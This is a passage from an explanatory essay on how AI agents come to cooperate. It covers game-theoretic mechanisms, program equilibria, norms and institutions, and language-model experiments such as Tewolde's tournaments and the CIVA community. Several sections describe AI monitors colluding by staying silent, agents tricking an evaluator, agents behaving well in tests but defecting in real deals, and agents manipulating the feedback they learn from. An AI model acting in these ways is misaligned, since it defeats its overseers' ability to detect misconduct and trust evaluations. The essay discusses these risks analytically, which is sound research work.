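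Reputation also requires strangers to judge other agents' disputes correctly, which isn't necessary when the same two agents keep meeting. And it requires a way to identify agents, since an agent could otherwise escape its record by coming back under a new name.

### Contracts and mediators

The other two mechanisms can work in a single encounter. Under a contract, the agents agree beforehand that anyone who pads an order while the other is honest will pay the victim an amount *t*. The cheat then gets 3 − *t* and the victim gets *t*. If the other agent is honest, A prefers honesty when 2 is more than 3 − *t*. If the other agent pads, A prefers honesty when *t* is more than 1. Both conditions come to the same thing, so honesty dominates if the payment is more than 1. With a payment of 1.5, the game looks like this:

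| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both agents sign and then order honestly, neither has to pay. But someone has to be able to tell a padded order from an honest one and make an unwilling agent pay. The payment also has to be in something both agents value.

Whether a contract leads to cooperation depends on how the agents make it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who found that players who can each promise payments without the other's consent still fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

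A *mediator* is a third party that offers to play on the agents' behalf. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for the one that delegates if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by playing for itself, because the mediator then defects for B. If B plays for itself, the mediator defects for A, which is what A would have done anyway. So delegating never leaves A worse off and sometimes leaves it better off.

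This mediator cannot fine anyone or make anyone use it. The agents only have to trust that it will keep to the terms it published. In the earlier example of two data centres on one power grid, the grid operator could offer to schedule both firms' computing on these terms.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues bring these results together in a theorem. It applies to any game with a finite number of players and moves in which some combination of moves would give every player more than an equilibrium of the game does. The players can get those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or can make contracts. They can also do so through repeated play or a full reputation record, provided the chance of another round is high enough.

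In all the proofs, everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, everyone falls back on the old equilibrium. Nobody can gain by refusing to fall back, since that was already an equilibrium. With mediators and contracts, the players first propose terms and vote on them. Each player approves only the terms that lead to the better outcome, because it expects the other players not to use any different terms.

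The theorem assumes that the payoffs include everything an agent cares about and that each agent sees exactly what the others did. It also assumes that the reputation record goes back without limit, the mediator keeps its word, and somebody enforces the contracts. These are strong assumptions, and although the theorem treats all four mechanisms alike, language models cooperate much more under some than under others. But the theorem doesn't require the agents to share any values or care about each other, which is a serious problem for the view that AI systems can be safe together only if they share values.

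### Agents that recognise their own kind

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that restraint can be rational even when two agents meet only once, with no record, contract or mediator, and even if rationality means maximising one's own interest. His reason is that an agent's disposition affects how others treat it. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with agents it recognises as sharing its disposition and defects against everyone else. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the move with the highest payoff, so in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it always defects.

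Whether the disposition benefits an agent depends on three numbers: the share *r* of constrained maximisers in the population, the chance *p* that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, and the chance *q* that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one passes itself off as constrained and exploits it. In every other case both sides defect and each gets 1.

A constrained maximiser gets 1 more than this when it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other. It gets 1 less when a pretender fools it. Its expected payoff is therefore

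1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gets 2 more than the default whenever it fools a constrained one, so it expects

1 + 2*rq*.

The first is larger when *rp* is more than (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p* / *q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a pretender. That ratio must be more than eleven if only a tenth are constrained maximisers, but only a little over two if nearly everyone is. A lone constrained maximiser among pretenders has nobody to cooperate with, so the first few would have to find one another.

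This derivation treats *r* as given, but if agents choose their dispositions, *r* depends on what they choose. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the disposition benefits an agent only if more than a fifth of the population has it, so a population could settle with everyone having it or no one having it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case applies only to a single actor joining a population of agents who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. That is a fair criticism of an argument about what all rational agents would choose together, but it matters less to a developer releasing one agent into a market where most others already have fixed habits.

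Even if it was rational for A to acquire the disposition, it is unclear why A should act on it once B has recognised A and decided to cooperate, since A would then get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on. Many philosophers disagree, because a disposition can be worth acquiring even if it later leads one to act foolishly. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how agents would come to internalise the disposition, and looks to repeated interaction for a better account.

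Part of this puzzle goes away for software. A programmer can write a disposition to restraint into an agent before it meets anyone, and the agent will then act on it whether or not each step counts as rational. The remaining questions are whether the agent can rewrite itself and whether others can tell what the programmer wrote.

### Programs that read each other

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) turned the idea into working programs. These "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

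The programs could read and run one another, which can easily keep them from reaching a decision. If one program must copy its opponent's move and the other must do the opposite, neither can choose a move. Even "cooperate if the other would cooperate" can run for ever when the program meets its own copy, since each copy waits for the other's result. Danielson found approximations that avoid this, at least against copies of themselves and other familiar opponents.

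One was a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Another, the *reciprocal cooperator*, cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own. From the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, one can work out what each program gets with these payoffs:

| | Against a copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
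| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The constrained maximiser and the reciprocal cooperator also get 2 each when they meet. The reciprocal cooperator scores at least as well as the constrained maximiser against every opponent here, by exploiting agents that cooperate unconditionally. One can defend this as a way to discourage second-order free riders. Still, a designer who chose programs by score alone would end up with one that keeps its bargains but cheats agents that trust it without asking for one.

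In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined such games in general terms. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two CliqueBots meet, each gets 2. A player that submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium even if the game is played only once.

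CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. The reason they cooperate is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If there were a short enough proof of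 this, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this much, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove that the copies cooperate.

A program that gives others the benefit of the doubt can be exploited. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. What happens when they meet was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it and checked the proof by computer. The two programs follow the same rule with cooperation and defection swapped, so they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot gets a payoff of 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

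### Faking a disposition

Under Gauthier's condition, whether a disposition to restraint benefits an agent depends heavily on detecting pretenders, and clever agents may be good at pretending. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while *p* stays at 0.6, the ratio of *p* to *q* falls from 6 to 2, and the disposition no longer benefits the agent in any population.

Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that see only part of each other's programs. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move the first player chooses. They show that program equilibria in pure strategies can then produce only the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Learning a great deal about the other agent doesn't help if none of it determines what that agent will do.

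Testing has the same weakness. An agent that can tell a test from a real deal can cooperate in every test and defect in the real deal. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to notice when someone is testing them. Their simulations suggest that partial knowledge still helps. As programs learned more about each other, they could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and more of it survived when successful programs spread through the population.

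Repeated play needs less insight into the other agent, because a pretender has to cooperate to keep pretending. But the pretender could wait for a deal big enough to outweigh the loss of all later ones. Suppose one order is ten times the usual size. Padding it gains 10, while each later round of retaliation loses only 1, so honesty is the better choice only if the agents expect at least ten more rounds. That requires the chance of another round, after each one, to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Agents that can't verify each other's dispositions might do better to split a large deal into many small ones.

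### Peace on bad terms

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but agents may not reach it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, nobody gains by signing the contract if they expect everyone else to reject it. Program games have the same problem, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

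Two agents can fail to cooperate even when both are willing to. Suppose one developer releases CliqueBot and another releases DupocBot. CliqueBot defects because DupocBot's code differs from its own. DupocBot then finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate, so it defects too. Each gets a payoff of 1, although either would have cooperated with a copy of itself. Rival developers may therefore have to agree on a standard before their agents can cooperate with each other.

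Repeated play can also support lopsided arrangements. Suppose A demands to exploit B in every third round, with both cooperating in the other two, and threatens to defect forever if B resists. A then averages about 2.33 per round and B about 1.33. If the chance of another round is high enough, B does better to accept this than to face permanent defection, which would earn it only 1 per round. B could threaten A in the same way and demand equal terms. The payoffs don't determine whose threat prevails, so the agents again have a bargaining problem, even though each has a good reason to keep whatever bargain they reach. An agent too weak to retaliate may get even less than B does here.

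### When the restraint is a cartel

The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 also fit two sellers who can each keep prices high or undercut the other. If both keep prices high, each earns 2. If only one undercuts, that seller earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both undercut, each earns 1. By the definitions so far, a cartel is a case of mutual restraint, even though its customers pay higher prices.

One of the four games Tewolde and colleagues used in their tests is very close to this. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to go just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2. The outcome counted as cooperative is for both to charge 5, which a competition regulator would probably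 call price fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else, and advise caution in using their results.

Cooperation between agents may also harm the people trying to keep AI safe. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work and report any misconduct. If each of two agents is tempted to report the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperation" means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. These mechanisms don't seem to explain why an agent would end its own run, since it then can't collect a reward in a later round.

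Removing any condition that supports cooperation might help break up a cartel. Courts can refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts. An overseer can give AI monitors new partners each time and hide their past reports. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that the designers of such systems should control how much the agents can know about one another. But two rival firms' agents may need that knowledge to stop sabotaging each other, so a general policy of keeping agents ignorant would prevent good bargains as well as bad ones.

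Who counts as a player matters more. The theorem covers only outcomes that are better for every player, and in the sellers' game the customers aren't players. If they were, high prices wouldn't be better for every player, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the cartel. But the sellers could still keep prices high if their customers had no way to respond.

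## Norms and institutions in place of agreement

Most countries ban price fixing. Customers who overpay because of a cartel can complain to a regulator, which can fine the sellers even though it was not a party to their deal. Sellers will mostly obey the ban if they expect a large enough fine, whether or not they agree that the ban is just.

Leibo and colleagues, who doubt that rational agents would all come to hold the same values, think that human societies generally work in this way and that AI safety should learn from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

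1. People will go on disagreeing about values.
2. Societies whose members disagree deeply can still be peaceful, because conventions, norms and institutions guide conduct and settle disputes.
3. Nobody can fully specify what people want from an AI system, so some misalignment will remain however well developers train it.
4. AI safety should therefore concentrate less on perfecting each system's values and more on building the norms and institutions that stop conflicts from getting out of hand.

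Most of the argument depends on the second step. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations and driving skills cross a city safely, and rival parties can pass laws together if they respect the legislature's procedures. People obey rules they dislike for various reasons. Someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because the process was fair. Others obey out of habit, because the system benefits them, or because the state would force them to, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation.

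All these examples involve humans, who need sleep, fear prison and are roughly equal in strength. Many rules implicitly rely on these traits. For example, anyone may write to a member of parliament, and that works because writing a letter takes time. An AI agent could send a million letters in an afternoon. So human history is good evidence that peace is compatible with deep disagreement, but weaker evidence that existing institutions could keep the peace among AI systems.

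The third step also does not fully support the fourth. If training always leaves some misalignment, institutions are a sensible second line of defence, but that is no reason to put less effort into training.

### One agent, two villages

Leibo and colleagues judge an AI system by its *appropriateness*, meaning whether its conduct fits the norms of the setting, whatever the system's own values. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps people write comedy and unacceptable from one that provides technical support. A system that can't tell which setting it is in has to be bland enough to be acceptable in every setting.

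Suppose one AI agent controls the irrigation gates for two villages on the same canal. The east village gives every household an equal turn and posts each household's water use on a board so everyone can check for cheating. The west village sends water to the fields that need it most, and its people think it shameful to expose a neighbour's water use. If the agent followed a single code of conduct in both, it would offend at least one village. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles for such cases.

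*Contextual grounding* means giving the agent the information about its surroundings that a local person would take for granted, such as which village it is dealing with, who holds which role, and whether today is a holiday. Much of this information is personal, but Leibo and colleagues argue that privacy is itself a matter of appropriateness, since it depends on whether information flows where the setting's norms allow. On this view, the agent may send a household's figures to East's board but must not show them to anyone in West.

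*Community customisation* lets each village shape the rules the agent follows there, within limits that the wider society sets. *Continual adaptation* means the agent keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. If a drought makes East's farmers angry about equal turns, the agent should detect that the norm is changing.

None of this determines how much water each village gets. East would split the canal equally and West by need, so customisation leads to a deadlock at the main gate. The fourth principle, *polycentric governance*, divides rule-making among several overlapping authorities. Leibo and colleagues take the idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Here, each village could govern its own gates, a canal authority with members from both villages could govern the main gate, and the government could set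 safety rules for everyone. Likewise, the company that trained the underlying model could maintain basic safeguards while a local developer adapted the model to the canal.

This arrangement lets the villages keep their own norms, but its success depends on how well the authorities handle the areas where their responsibilities overlap. If the canal authority wanted to publish West's water use to prove that it had divided the water fairly, someone would have to decide whether the authority's rule or the village's took priority.

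### Learning a rule without knowing its purpose

Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn norms mainly from *sanctions*, meaning positive and negative reactions to conduct. Suppose the agent opens a gate in East on a market day and several farmers complain. It opens the same gate on other days and nobody objects. After a few weeks, it can predict that opening gates on market days will bring complaints, and it stops opening them on those days.

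The agent has now learned a norm without knowing what it is for. Perhaps the canal needs a day each week to refill, or perhaps an elder once wanted everyone at the market that day. The farmers may not know either. Leibo and colleagues point to research on traditional technologies showing that people often rely on inherited methods without understanding why they work. They think the same is true of moral rules. People punish violations of useful and useless rules in much the same way, so it is hard to tell from inside a culture which rules are useful.

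In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, including Leibo, built simple learning agents along these lines. Each agent could see all the sanctions in its group and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproved of. They developed shared norms, although no agent could see another's goals.

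Learning from sanctions is weak because people can only punish what they notice. An agent that wastes water at night may get no complaints, and an agent that does get complaints may learn to hide the waste. Many deployed language models also don't update their parameters as they work, so a complaint changes their later conduct only if the system stores and consults it or the developer uses it in further training.

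### Why silly rules might help

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued that *silly* rules are not purely wasteful, even if agents can't distinguish them from useful ones. They call a rule silly if following it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. In their model, members of a group repeatedly decide whether to stay. Staying is worthwhile if enough of the others will punish people who break important rules, and members estimate this from what they have seen others do.

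Silly rules provide information about enforcement, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a newcomer to East thinks the village is equally likely to be strict, punishing 80% of violations, or lax, punishing only 20%. A violation is then four times as likely to be punished if the village is strict. Water theft is rare, so the newcomer sees only one theft in the first month. The villagers punish it, which raises the odds that the village is strict to 4 to 1. If the newcomer also sees them punish four people for opening gates on market days, the odds rise to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the villagers instead ignore those four violations, the odds become 64 to 1 that the village is lax, and the newcomer can leave before losing much water.

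In the model, silly rules made groups more robust when members doubted enforcement that was in fact sound, and helped members adapt faster when enforcement was weak. This depends on people enforcing silly and important rules about equally strictly. If East's farmers strictly enforce the rules about market days but often let theft go unpunished, the newcomer will trust them too much.

Raphael Köster and colleagues, again including Leibo, tested a related idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its harm was delayed, so the agents had trouble connecting it with eating the berry. The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the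 poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents could punish others for breaking a taboo, and the researchers gave them an incentive to do so.

The agents avoided the poison better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than illness. The extra taboo further improved their overall results, mainly in the middle stages of learning, because it gave them more practice at enforcing rules. Agents learned to comply with rules only after others had learned to enforce them.

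Both studies used simple learning agents far less capable than today's language models. A language model can read East's rules and may not need the practice. The berry experiment also can't explain why an agent with its own goals would bother to punish, because the researchers built in an incentive to do so. The result about information may carry over better, since an agent that skipped every rule it considered pointless would make it harder for others to judge whether it would keep the important ones.

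### When other agents respond

Trivedi and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can't show that an agent will behave well after release, because releasing it changes how everyone around it behaves. If they are right, institutions are more necessary than they would be if developers could rely on such tests.

Suppose a chip supplier has always cut its prices on Fridays to clear stock. A purchasing agent finds this pattern in old records and moves a share *x* of its orders to Friday. At the old discount, this would save its firm 10*x*. But the supplier notices the extra demand and shrinks the discount by the same share, so the firm actually saves 10*x*(1 − *x*).

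| Share of orders moved to Friday | Saving predicted from old records | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of change *endogenous non-stationarity*. An environment is non-stationary if its rules of cause and effect, or the rewards it offers, change over time. The change is endogenous if it happens because others respond to the agent's release. If a supplier raised its prices every winter, the environment would also be non-stationary, but the agent would not be the cause.

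The table also illustrates what they call the *self-undermining property*. Once the agent has moved half its orders, any further change that looks better on the old records makes the real result worse. In general, let *J*<sub>train</sub> be the agent's score on historical data and *J*<sub>deploy</sub> its score after others have responded. The property holds if

∇*J*<sub>train</sub> · ∇*J*<sub>deploy</sub> < 0,

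where ∇ gives the direction in which a score rises fastest as one adjusts the agent. In the example, the two slopes are 10 and 10 − 20*x*, so their product is negative when *x* is more than one half.

Trivedi and colleagues write that optimising alone is self-undermining for any AI system that acts among other intelligent agents. They prove this only for cases where the pattern the agent exploits depends on others behaving as before, and where the others' responses hurt the agent by more than it gains directly. If the supplier had responded to the Friday orders by stocking more chips, the agent might have done better than the records predicted.

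An agent that loses its discount mostly harms its own firm, which has an incentive to fix the problem. An agent that does well for its owner while making society worse off is more worrying. Trivedi and colleagues define the *equilibrium selection risk* of a release that moves a society from one equilibrium to another as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus the welfare of the new one. In the earlier game of data formats, a popular new agent that moved both firms from the good format to the clumsy one would lower their total payoff from 4 to 2, so the risk would be 2.

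Trivedi and colleagues argue that a developer could not predict all these responses in advance, because some situations will have no precedent, people change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction, and there are too many combinations of people, firms and algorithms to model. These are good reasons to expect errors, but not to give up on prediction, since some responses, such as the chip supplier's, are easy to predict. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if the people affected could not contest its decisions, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they consider illegitimate.

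They propose instead to test agents against partners that adapt strategically, so that the score reflects how the whole group fares. They also suggest that researchers design institutions together with the agents. Researchers could then adjust a marketplace's rules for bidding, communication and reputation as the traders learn.

Some people think one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting agents, which can collude, deadlock or race each other to the bottom. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system would have to deal with people, firms and other algorithms, and that nothing would check it if its alignment were slightly wrong. They accept that decentralisation guarantees nothing by itself. Their argument is a fair criticism of relying on one system, but it doesn't show that having many is safer.

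### What the institutions themselves require

For the two villages to settle a dispute through the canal authority, both must already accept that they should not blow up each other's gates while they wait for the decision. So some agreement seems to come before the institution. Leibo and colleagues largely concede this, writing that coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as products of history that people defend because they work, not as timeless truths.

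This concession doesn't mean that AI systems must share values, because an AI agent can follow a procedural norm without valuing it. But the systems have to share some rules, and somebody has to choose them. Suppose West's customs denied water to widows. Community customisation would allow this unless the wider society's limits forbade it, and those limits would reflect somebody's view of what people owe one another.

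Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that attempts to write down neutral moral principles bring in the writers' own cultural assumptions. The same warning applies to courts, open debate and the protection of pluralism, which they associate with liberal democracy. A community that settles disputes by consulting a priest might not regard these procedures as neutral. The institutional approach requires much less agreement than a complete shared ethics would, but it can't be neutral on every question.

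### Rules and the reasons for them

An agent that has learned a rule only from sanctions may not know what to do in a new case. Suppose a university asks for West's total water use, with no household named. The agent knows that villagers object when it reveals a neighbour's figures, but nobody has ever published totals, so it can't tell whether villagers would object to those too. If it knew the rule was meant to protect households from shame, it could reasonably send the total.

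Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions need explicit accounts of values and norms that include the reasons behind them. They criticise two common alternatives, preference rankings and plain text. A preference ranking records what someone chose but not why, so it looks the same whether a person puts career before family out of ambition or under pressure. Plain text has too little structure to guide reasoning reliably. The instruction "be helpful", for example, doesn't settle whether a system given a student's take-home exam should provide the answers, explain the ideas or refuse.

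They propose *thick models of value*, which specify what counts as a value or norm and how values and norms connect, but not which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. Two agents with opposed values could then still inspect and reason about each other's values.

Oliver Klingefjord, who also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, and colleagues developed one such method. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. Someone who begins by quoting the Bible may come to emphasise whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by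 moving from one value to another in that situation, and a graph combines their judgments. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a result without sharing the values behind it. But the participants all came from one country, and they were judging how a chatbot should talk to somebody else. People with more at stake, such as farmers who could lose their water, might be less willing to accept a result they disagreed with.

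Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI negotiators could commit to each other to act on certain values. A purchasing agent that credibly committed to honest dealing would tell its partner what to expect in many situations that no contract mentions. But a dishonest agent could make the same commitment, and Edelman and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open question. They also describe thick models of value as still mostly theoretical.

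Leibo and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about asking people to explain their rules. If people often don't know why they have a rule, they may invent a reason when asked. Stating reasons can also reopen a dispute that the rule had settled. One farmer in West may support secrecy because it spares poor families embarrassment, while another suspects that it protects the biggest water users. They can keep the same rule for years as long as nobody makes them agree on its purpose. In familiar cases, an agent may do best to follow the rule as people practise it. When a new case arises, it needs the reasons, and asking the villagers would be safer than guessing.

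### Who has power over the rules

Even good procedures may serve some people better than others. LaCroix analyses alignment along three axes: *objectives* (whether the system's formal goal captures what its principal really wants), *information* (whether people can observe, understand and verify what the system does) and *principals* (whose interests count). Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and may set them back.

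Suppose the canal authority tells its agent to maximise the total harvest. If most of the extra grain belongs to two landowners, the total harvest is a poor measure of the villages' welfare, and the agent has a problem with its objective. If only the company that built the agent can inspect its decisions, there is also a problem with information. If landowners chose the goal and tenant farmers had no say, there is a problem with principals. Giving the tenants a vote would help with the last problem but make the agent's goal harder to specify, because tenants and landowners want different things.

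LaCroix treats power largely as control over information. Those who build and run a system know how it works, while people affected by it often can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. The problems can reinforce one another, as in predictive policing. A system meant to prevent crime may learn from arrest records, which reflect where police have been as well as where crimes occur. It then sends more police to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The extra arrests seem to confirm its predictions, and the residents, who know most about the error, have the least power to correct it.

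This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that agreement on a fair procedure can replace agreement on values. LaCroix accepts that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who decides. But the resulting goal may be a poor measure of what people wanted, and they may be unable to check whether the system is following it. People with more expertise and information will also have more influence over the procedure. So institutions have to address all three problems, for instance with liability rules, independent audits, and representation for the people affected.

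LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread into more areas of life and affect more kinds of people. That supports Leibo and colleagues' preference for many specialised systems over one that has to suit everybody. If East and West each had their own agent, neither agent would have to satisfy both villages. But the villages would still want the same water, and their agents would meet at the main gate. LaCroix's framework is about people delegating tasks to AI systems, and it offers little guidance on how two such agents should treat each other.

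### Institutions that move too slowly

Institutions can also fail because the world changes faster than they do. In the nineteenth century, industrialised European powers threatened China in ways its old institutions could not handle. China's rulers and reformers spent decades trying to redesign them, amid wars, rebellions and the fall of the last dynasty. Even a society with a rich tradition of roles and duties may be unable to invent new ones in time.

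The gap in speed could be much larger with AI. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change a model's behaviour in days, while organisations may need months to make similar changes and new laws can take years. Continual adaptation would help an agent keep up with its community, but the community would still be slow to respond when the agent changes.

One answer is to use AI to make institutions faster. Trivedi and colleagues discuss *digital institutions*, which would classify agents' conduct as acceptable or unacceptable as fast as the agents act, so that other agents could coordinate their responses. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that negotiate for the public, using a structured account of the public's values, and give reasons that people can audit. If a company's AI planned a project that would displace thousands of residents, the residents' AI representative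 could object before the project received its permits.

These proposals might close the gap in speed, but they make the referee another AI system. The villagers would have to trust an AI judge to restrain the AI that runs their gates, perhaps with no time to review its rulings before the water was gone. If both came from the same developer, they might have the same faults.

A capable agent might also interfere with the sanctions it is supposed to learn from, for example by persuading farmers not to complain or flooding the canal authority with fake praise. Leibo and colleagues respond that people should design decentralised feedback mechanisms that get stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build them. Having several independent sources of feedback would at least make manipulation harder, since an agent that fooled the farmers would still have to tamper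 with the water meters and deceive an outside auditor. This works only if no agent or coalition is powerful enough to corrupt or ignore every source.

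## Experiments with communities of AI agents

In theory, selfish agents can cooperate if they have enforceable contracts or a mediator they trust. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do so by putting groups of them together. Some results seem to support the claim that good mechanisms are enough to prevent conflict, whatever the agents value, while others seem to support the opposite claim, that the agents' values decide the outcome.

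### Selfish models with contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested all four mechanisms in their theorem: repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and two other games. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot. Every model played with every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

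In the plain games, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The mechanisms changed this by very different amounts. The table below shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
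|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners' records** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with partners' own records only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repeated play with one partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play lost nearly half its effect when partners changed every round, even though the models could see each new partner's record. The models seem to have used these records poorly, since they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Adding the records of partners' partners, which should help in theory, made the models do worse.

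For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without a mechanism, this switching drove out the more cooperative models. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, the switching drove out the models that cooperated poorly, and the remaining population cooperated almost perfectly. The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoffs, so this result didn't require them to care about each other.

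But the gains were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. GPT-4o scored 0.45. The models proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them, so a weaker model could end up with poor terms it had helped choose.

These results are good evidence that selfish models can cooperate under the right rules. They are weaker evidence that mechanisms work whatever the agents value, because every model had the same instruction to collect points. A player that wanted its rival to lose, even if that meant fewer points for itself, would have had different incentives under the same rules.

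### Agents with altered values

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the rules of a simulated community fixed and varied its residents' values. The community, CIVA, has 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, who work in three factories. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day, starts with enough for about eight days, and dies if it runs out.

A factory with *n* workers produces a fraction 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.3(*n* − 6)</sup>) of its capacity, and its workers share the output equally. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25 units a day. If the residents spread out evenly, they would produce about 17 units, which is too little to feed everyone. If they merged the factories into one and all worked there, they would produce 24.9 units. So the residents have a lot to gain from organising themselves, and they can send messages, give each other resources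 and propose mergers.

They can also attack. An attacker with the same resources as its victim has a 50% chance of success, and one with two more units has about an 88% chance. If the attack succeeds, the victim dies and the attacker takes everything the victim had. If it fails, nothing happens to the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which includes benevolence, security, power and tradition. They used a short prompt to strengthen one value at a time or to "remove" it by telling the agent to reject it. The prompt against benevolence, for example, told agents to act "with indifference toward others' needs". On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, this lowered GPT-4o's benevolence from 5.5 to 1.2, while the prompt in favour of benevolence raised it only to 5.9.

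The main measure of success was the average population over the run, as a fraction of the starting population:

(1/*T*) × Σ *N*<sub>*t*</sub> / *N*<sub>0</sub>,

where *N*<sub>*t*</sub> is the population on day *t*, *N*<sub>0</sub> is the starting population and *T* is the number of days. A community that stays at 25 scores 1. One that keeps all 25 residents for half the run and then dies out scores 0.5. Residents can also pay to create new ones, so the score can go above 1.

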